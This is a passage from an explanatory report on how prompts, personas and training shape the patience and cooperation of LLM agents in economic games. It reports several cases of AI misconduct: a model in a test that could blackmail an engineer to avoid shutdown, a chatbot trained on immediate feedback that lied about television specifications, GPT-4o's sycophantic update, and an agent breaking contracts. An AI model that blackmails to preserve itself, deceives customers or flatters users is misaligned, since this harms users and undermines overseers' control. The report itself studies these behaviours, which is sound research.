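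Both effects are small, and they may not apply to time at all. The averages cover six questions, five of them about risk or the framing of gambles. The average would be the same if only the time question rose, by 26 points, or if only the other five rose, by about 5 points each. Expected utility is also a theory of choice under risk, so an instruction to use it doesn't specify how to weigh next month against today.

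Longer instructions did worse. Bini and colleagues tried adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which didn't reduce the biases. When they added a summary of the best-known research on human biases about risk and told the models to avoid those mistakes, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like ones rose by about 20. By describing the biased answers, the summary may have led the models to give them. These tests covered three questions about risk, so nobody knows whether a warning against present bias would also backfire. An owner who wants to include one should test it first.

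### Characters that have the wrong effect

Assigning an agent a character sometimes changes its preferences a great deal. In the marshmallow experiment, agents playing children were far more likely to eat early than agents playing adults. But the personas in the job-search study by Cook and colleagues hardly changed the models' patience, and other characters have pushed models in opposite directions.

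Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of a model play either a person with a stable job or a patient in treatment for heroin addiction. In their benchmark human study, heroin patients had a discount rate k of 0.025 per day, about twice that of other people. The table shows the models' average k on the standard questionnaire and with the second method, which varies the later sum until the model switches its choice.

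| Model and method | Stable job | Heroin patient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| 8 billion, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| 4 billion, switching points | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| 8 billion, switching points | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| 4 billion, switching points with reasoning | 0.043 | 0.226 |
| 8 billion, switching points with reasoning | 0.086 | 0.051 |

On the questionnaire, the persona made both models less patient by a factor of about 1.6, close to the human ratio. With switching points, it made the smaller model less patient and the larger one more patient. These averages are rough because they leave out every question on which a model never switched. The 0.226 average, for example, comes from only 3 of the 27 questions.

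The models' explanations matched their choices, though. When the larger model reasoned as a heroin patient, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. In one explanation, it wrote that "delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery". The smaller model mostly wrote that it needed the money now.

Both are reasonable ways to play the part. People in treatment tend to discount steeply, but much of the writing about recovery praises self-control, and the prompt didn't specify which the model should imitate. "A patient investor" is less ambiguous, but it doesn't indicate whether the investor would wait for a return of 5% or 50%.

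Even emphasizing long-term thinking doesn't affect all models the same way. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and presented it in eight ways. The version that emphasized long-term thinking was one of the two that produced the largest disagreements across models, and some model families moved in opposite directions. Several models were already choosing the later sum nearly every time, so the emphasis could hardly make them more patient.

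Han and colleagues ran 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each, in which five models each played against a copy of itself in five languages. One line of the prompt described the agent as either cooperative or selfish. The payoffs were penalties that the agents had to keep as low as possible. In the basic version, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the incentives.

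The table shows how many percentage points more often the agents cooperated when the prompt called them cooperative than when it called them selfish.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91 | −68 |

With small penalties, every model cooperated more when it was supposed to be selfish. Grok and Qwen3 did so with large penalties too. The size of the penalties also affected cooperation. Changing only that size moved Grok's overall cooperation rate between 27% and 91%.

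Han and colleagues don't know why the instruction backfired. The models may sometimes have treated the penalties as rewards. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the two actions would swap roles. The action that the researchers count as cooperation would earn 10 against a partner who chose the other one, making it the selfish choice. The Chinese and Arabic prompts could encourage this mistake, because they list penalties and then tell the agent to maximise its reward. But if the persona had no effect in the other three languages, these two could lower the average by at most 40 points, and Qwen3's gap was much larger. To explain the whole gap, the models would have to make the same mistake in other languages too. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored the moves correctly, but not that the models had interpreted the game correctly. Running the game again with rewards instead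 of penalties would be an easy way to test this.

Neither persona includes anything about time. If its partner reciprocates, a selfish agent that plans ahead has good reason to cooperate for most of a ten-round game, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's experiment. An owner who calls an agent "cooperative" is asking it to take a certain attitude to other people, not to value next month's orders.

Researchers can also check whether a persona's effect comes from its content or its format. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes writing the same persona as prose, a list and a table to see whether the agents play differently. If a "patient investor" persona changes cooperation by 10 points, and putting the same description in a table changes it by 8, the experiment provides very little evidence about the effect of patience.

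*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) extends this check to pairs of agents. It measures how much a change of format alters a model's cooperation against four simple programs, including Tit for Tat, and subtracts this from the change when two language models play each other. A positive difference means that the interaction amplifies the effect. This could easily happen in a long relationship, because one extra defection caused by the change may provoke retaliation, and both agents read the record of these moves before making their next one.

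## What does training contribute?

If two models receive the same prompt and behave differently, the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. Such differences are large for cooperation. It is harder to tell which part of training causes them, because developers change many things at once from one model to the next. Experiments that change one part of training at a time give clearer answers, but mostly for small models and for tasks other than trade.

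### Different models, same prompt

Affonso used the same prompt format and randomness setting for all 25 models, with no system prompt. The table shows how often models from three developers cooperated, averaged over ten games, including the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% (39.3% with reasoning on) | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
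| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5% (26.5% with reasoning on); 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

Part of the range from 1.5% to 71.5% comes from differences in the models' partners, since the larger models played only against simple programs and the smaller ones also played each other. A partner's moves can't influence first-round choices, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is even wider in that round.

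The rates in the table only partly support Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation. The developer accounts for about 36% of the variance among these 20 models, and nearly all of that comes from Anthropic's higher rates. Among OpenAI and Google models alone, it accounts for about 2%. Anthropic's lead is also limited to its larger models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than GPT-4o mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

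Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose over successive generations of Google's. GPT-4o mini cooperated half the time, while its successor GPT-5 Mini did so about one time in sixteen. The larger models didn't follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

All 25 models scored much more alike in coordination games. Affonso suggests that the models learned strategic skill from similar pretraining text, and that each developer's post-training then made them more or less cooperative. That is plausible, but developers also differ in their pretraining data, the size and design of their models, and how much they train small models to imitate larger ones. Affonso acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause.

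Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. R1, which received extra reinforcement learning to make it reason at length, cooperated 36.6% of the time, and V3 31.0%. The gap was larger after a partner had defected, when R1 cooperated 22.8% of the time and V3 8.8%. Post-training can evidently change how forgiving a model is. But this is a single pair of models, and the overall difference of about six percentage points is small compared with the differences between developers' models.

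A model may cooperate out of generosity or habit as well as patience, so none of these rates measures patience. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round suggests that it had cooperated earlier to gain more in later rounds. The training that made Claude more cooperative, however, may not have changed how much it values future gains.

### Rewards that come too early

Training can make a model favour quick gains by rewarding each reply before anyone knows its consequences. If flattery pleases users today but makes them trust the model less next month, a score given today includes only the benefit.

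In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

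OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more complicated explanation. The update did add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It didn't report training a version with only the new reward, so the episode is only suggestive evidence about short-term feedback.

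The checks before release were similarly short-term. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Once the problem was clear, the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, before it restored the older model. A prompt could therefore offset part of the effect of training.

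### Rewards that wait for the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of early feedback. They trained small Llama models to advise customers who couldn't see the products' features. Another language model played the customer and decided what to buy. In one version, it judged the advice at the end of the conversation, and in the other, it first learned what happened after the purchase, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer wanted.

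As training on immediate judgements went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied but gained less from their purchases. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on later judgements correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

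| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so the developer couldn't have used feedback from the end of the conversation to tell which one served them better. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can determine whether a model deceives its customers, but it isn't evidence that either chatbot weighed the future. The customer judged a single purchase in both versions, and a chatbot could earn a good judgement by learning to describe products truthfully, even if it had no interest in future orders.

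The delay also mattered less than the information it brought. The outcome came from a simulation that didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the chatbot couldn't improve its score by raising the customer's hopes. If the chatbot could have influenced the reported outcome, waiting longer for the judgement might not have helped.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing only the horizon. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to help users write documents, solve mathematics problems and write code. To score a reply, they had another model play the user for a few more turns, then judged the whole conversation by its result, its length and how engaging it was. On the document task, they varied the number of simulated turns from zero to three. Rewards that included simulated later turns produced better results than the same kind of reward without them, and two turns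 gave the best balance between performance and the amount of computation.

The trained models learned to ask clarifying questions. A question such as "Which tone do you want?" delays the answer by a turn but can save several rounds of corrections. The habit carried over to a new task even when the model was trained only on code. That model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of clear ones, compared with 10%. This suggests that it learned partly to recognize when clarification was needed and partly to ask more often in general.

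Wu and colleagues also compared training with prompting. Telling the original model to ask questions raised its accuracy on the mathematics task from 11.0% to 12.5%, while one of the trained versions reached 16.5%. On the document task, scored by similarity to a target text, the prompt raised the score from 32.2 to 35.0, and the same kind of training raised it to 36.8. The prompt achieved about a quarter of the trained model's gain on the first task and three-fifths on the second. These shares may be very different for a supplier, because the conversations lasted only a few turns and the model could not gain by cheating its partner.

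### The discount factor in a training algorithm

Reinforcement learning algorithms often have their own discount factor, usually written γ. When scoring an action, the algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. This resembles the supplier's δ^t, but γ applies to the rewards a developer gives during training. After training, the model has no γ to apply to the payoffs in a prompt.

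Suppose a developer trains a model to choose between $100 now and $105 in a year. The model answers in one step and gets its training reward at once, so the discount factor γ hardly matters. The developer could produce a model that always waits, even with γ set to 0, by rewarding every choice to wait. Rewarding every choice of the $100 could likewise produce a model that never waits, even with γ set to 1.

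The steps may also have nothing to do with calendar time. If each token is a step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 500 tokens later counts for less than 1% of its full value, even though the action and the reward could both be part of a single answer that takes a few seconds to write.

Liang and colleagues use γ in yet another way, to reduce the weight of a user's later experiences in their formula for how much the user benefits from the chatbot's advice. A low γ would describe a user who cares little about next year, whatever the chatbot's own preferences.

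The algorithm's γ can matter when training contains long relationships. A developer might train an agent on the supplier's game, with each month's profit as the reward and a customer who leaves only after poor quality. With γ = 0.7 a month, the customer's future orders are worth about 23 in the training score, so training favours taking the 40. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 90, so training favours honesty.

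Even then, the agent might learn the habit of honest delivery instead of the calculation behind it. Raising the temptation to 100 would help to tell them apart, since an agent that applied a factor of 0.9 would now cheat, while an agent with the habit would still deliver good quality.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also train a model on text that explains how it should behave and why. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic gives the document "a crucial role" in training.

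Giving a model written reasons during training could help where rewards are hard to provide. A developer can't easily wait five years to see whether a customer stays, but it can explain to the model why keeping a promise matters. The explanation could also cover an agent that will never meet the same customer again, since people who hear that one copy of the model has cheated may stop trusting the others.

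Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas to test whether such lessons carry over to situations that the training didn't include. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. When the researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on one of these tests fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories of well-behaved AI systems cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

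Training on scenarios like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had this kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. By analogy, an agent that had practised only the supplier's game might deliver good quality there and still withhold the last payment on a catering contract.

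The analogy is only a reason to run the test, because refusing to blackmail someone doesn't require weighing a gain now against a relationship later. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate because of the company's written principles, which would fit the larger models' results but doesn't explain Haiku 4.5's 39%. A goal in the prompt can also override what a model learned from the principles, as when Claude Opus 5 broke many of its catering contracts.

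### Installing a chosen preference

The most direct evidence that training can set an economic preference concerns risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they continued its training on a narrow set of examples, to choose between investments according to a formula. The formula gives each investment the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, which measures risk, and β is the strength of the investor's dislike of risk. The original model behaved as if β were about 0.009. At that value, an investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% is worth 3.9, and one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is worth only 1.0.

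Buchanan and Foster trained one version of the model towards β = 0.0001 and another towards β = 0.0045. For each pair of investments, they calculated how strongly an investor with the chosen β should favour one option, then adjusted the model until its internal scores for the two answers differed by that amount. They tested both versions on pairs left out of training.

The measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Each differs from its target by more than three standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. In practice the errors are tiny. Unlike the original model, both trained versions would assign a higher value to the riskier investment in the example than to the safer one.

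Training also made the choices more consistent in some respects. When the two options were identical, the trained models hardly favoured either position in the list. But adding a plainly worse third option affected the more risk-averse version's choices more than the original's.

The same method could train a model to use a particular discount factor. With a target of 0.98 a month, $103 next month is worth $100.94 today, so training would make the model slightly favour it over $100 now. A harder test would be the supplier's game, which has no list of dated payments. If training had produced a general preference, the same factor should explain when the model cheats in that game. Buchanan and Foster tested their models on new investments in the same format and with one-token answers, so their results don't show that a trained preference persists in a different task or through a long chain of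 reasoning.

### Looking for patience inside a model

If training gives a model something like a time preference, researchers may be able to find it in the model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that often chose an investment that would pay too late. In one test, they copied activity from a run with one deadline into a run with another to see where this changed the choice. They found the same region with several methods, in the upper half of the model's layers.

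The model represented time horizons roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. Just before its answer began, this representation narrowed to a signal for either the short-term or the long-term option. At one layer, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity) identified the preferred option with 99.2% accuracy.

Reading a signal doesn't show that the model uses it, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the signal with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. At the best layer and strength, this raised the odds of the long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. If the model could give only the long-term or short-term answer, its chance of choosing the long-term one would have risen from about 54% to 80%. Slightly stronger steering made its writing worse.

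The researchers call this result suggestive, and it may reflect more than patience. The same vector shifted the model's free writing from dealing with urgent problems to discussing strategy, so it may make the model talk about the long term without making it value later payments more. The region also held information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so it wasn't devoted solely to time. Given its mistakes with deadlines, the model evidently made poor use of what it represented.

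The location of the signal also doesn't show where it came from. The model could have learned it from human text in pretraining or from examples in post-training. Running the same probe on versions saved at different stages of training would show when the signal appeared, and steering each version would show when it began to affect the model's choices.

Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found that patience may be linked to attitudes to risk. They trained a probe to find a direction in several models' activity running from avoiding risk to seeking it. When they pushed the models towards seeking risk, the models' implied discount rates fell, meaning they became more patient. In people, by contrast, avoiding risk tends to go with patience.

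A model might behave this way if it treated every delayed payment as a gamble, since lower risk aversion would then make it more willing to wait. Telling the model that the payment is guaranteed would test this explanation. If the link is real, an owner who used Buchanan and Foster's training method to make a model nearly indifferent to risk could also make it more patient without intending to.

The same push only weakly affected how the models divided money between themselves and others, and the effect varied by model. Leng and Nguyen conclude that social motives are largely separate from risk and time preferences. If so, training an agent to be generous might make it cooperate more without making it value the future more. This is another reason not to infer patience from cooperation rates.

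### How to divide the credit between training and prompt

An easy first step is to compare the same model before and after post-training. Affonso cites experiments in which training on human feedback amplified models' biases in moral choices relative to their base versions, so this approach works for other kinds of preference. A base model may not follow instructions, but Buchanan and Foster end their prompts with "I choose Option", which even a base model can complete. The experimenter can then read the model's preference from the scores it gives to "A" and "B".

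A fuller experiment would give copies of one base model the same basic assistant training, then train them further in different ways. Some would practise trading for a reward based on each month's profit, some would practise for a reward based on the total profit from a relationship, and some would instead be trained on documents about why promises matter. The experimenter would repeat each kind of training several times, because chance alone can make copies trained the same way differ.

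Each copy would then get the same prompts in games it hadn't seen in training. One prompt would give only the facts, one would ask for the highest profit this month, and one would ask for the highest total profit, each in several wordings. The games would separately vary the delay before payment, the chance of losing the customer and the immediate gain from dishonesty. This would show whether training or a prompt had made the agent weigh the future, or had only made it more honest in every game.

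The following invented figures show how to divide the results. They give the share of months in which a supplier delivers good quality when honesty is more profitable.

| | Prompt gives only the facts | Prompt asks for the highest total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each month's profit | 20% | 80% |
| Trained on total profit | 70% | 90% |

Training on total profit instead of monthly profit raises the average from 50% to 80%, and the prompt raises it from 45% to 85%. Training accounts for 31% of the variance among the four figures, and the prompt accounts for 55%. The remaining 14% is an interaction, because the prompt adds 60 points for the agent trained on monthly profit but only 20 for the agent trained on total profit. The interaction matters to an owner because it shows how much a good prompt can make up for the wrong training.

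These shares would depend on which prompts and kinds of training the experimenter chose. In EconEvals, nearly all the variation in discount rates came from the choice of model, but the prompts differed only in the user's name. In the catering experiment, by contrast, a short instruction prevented most breaches. To get shares that apply to real agents, the experimenter would have to use prompts like those owners write and training methods like those developers use.
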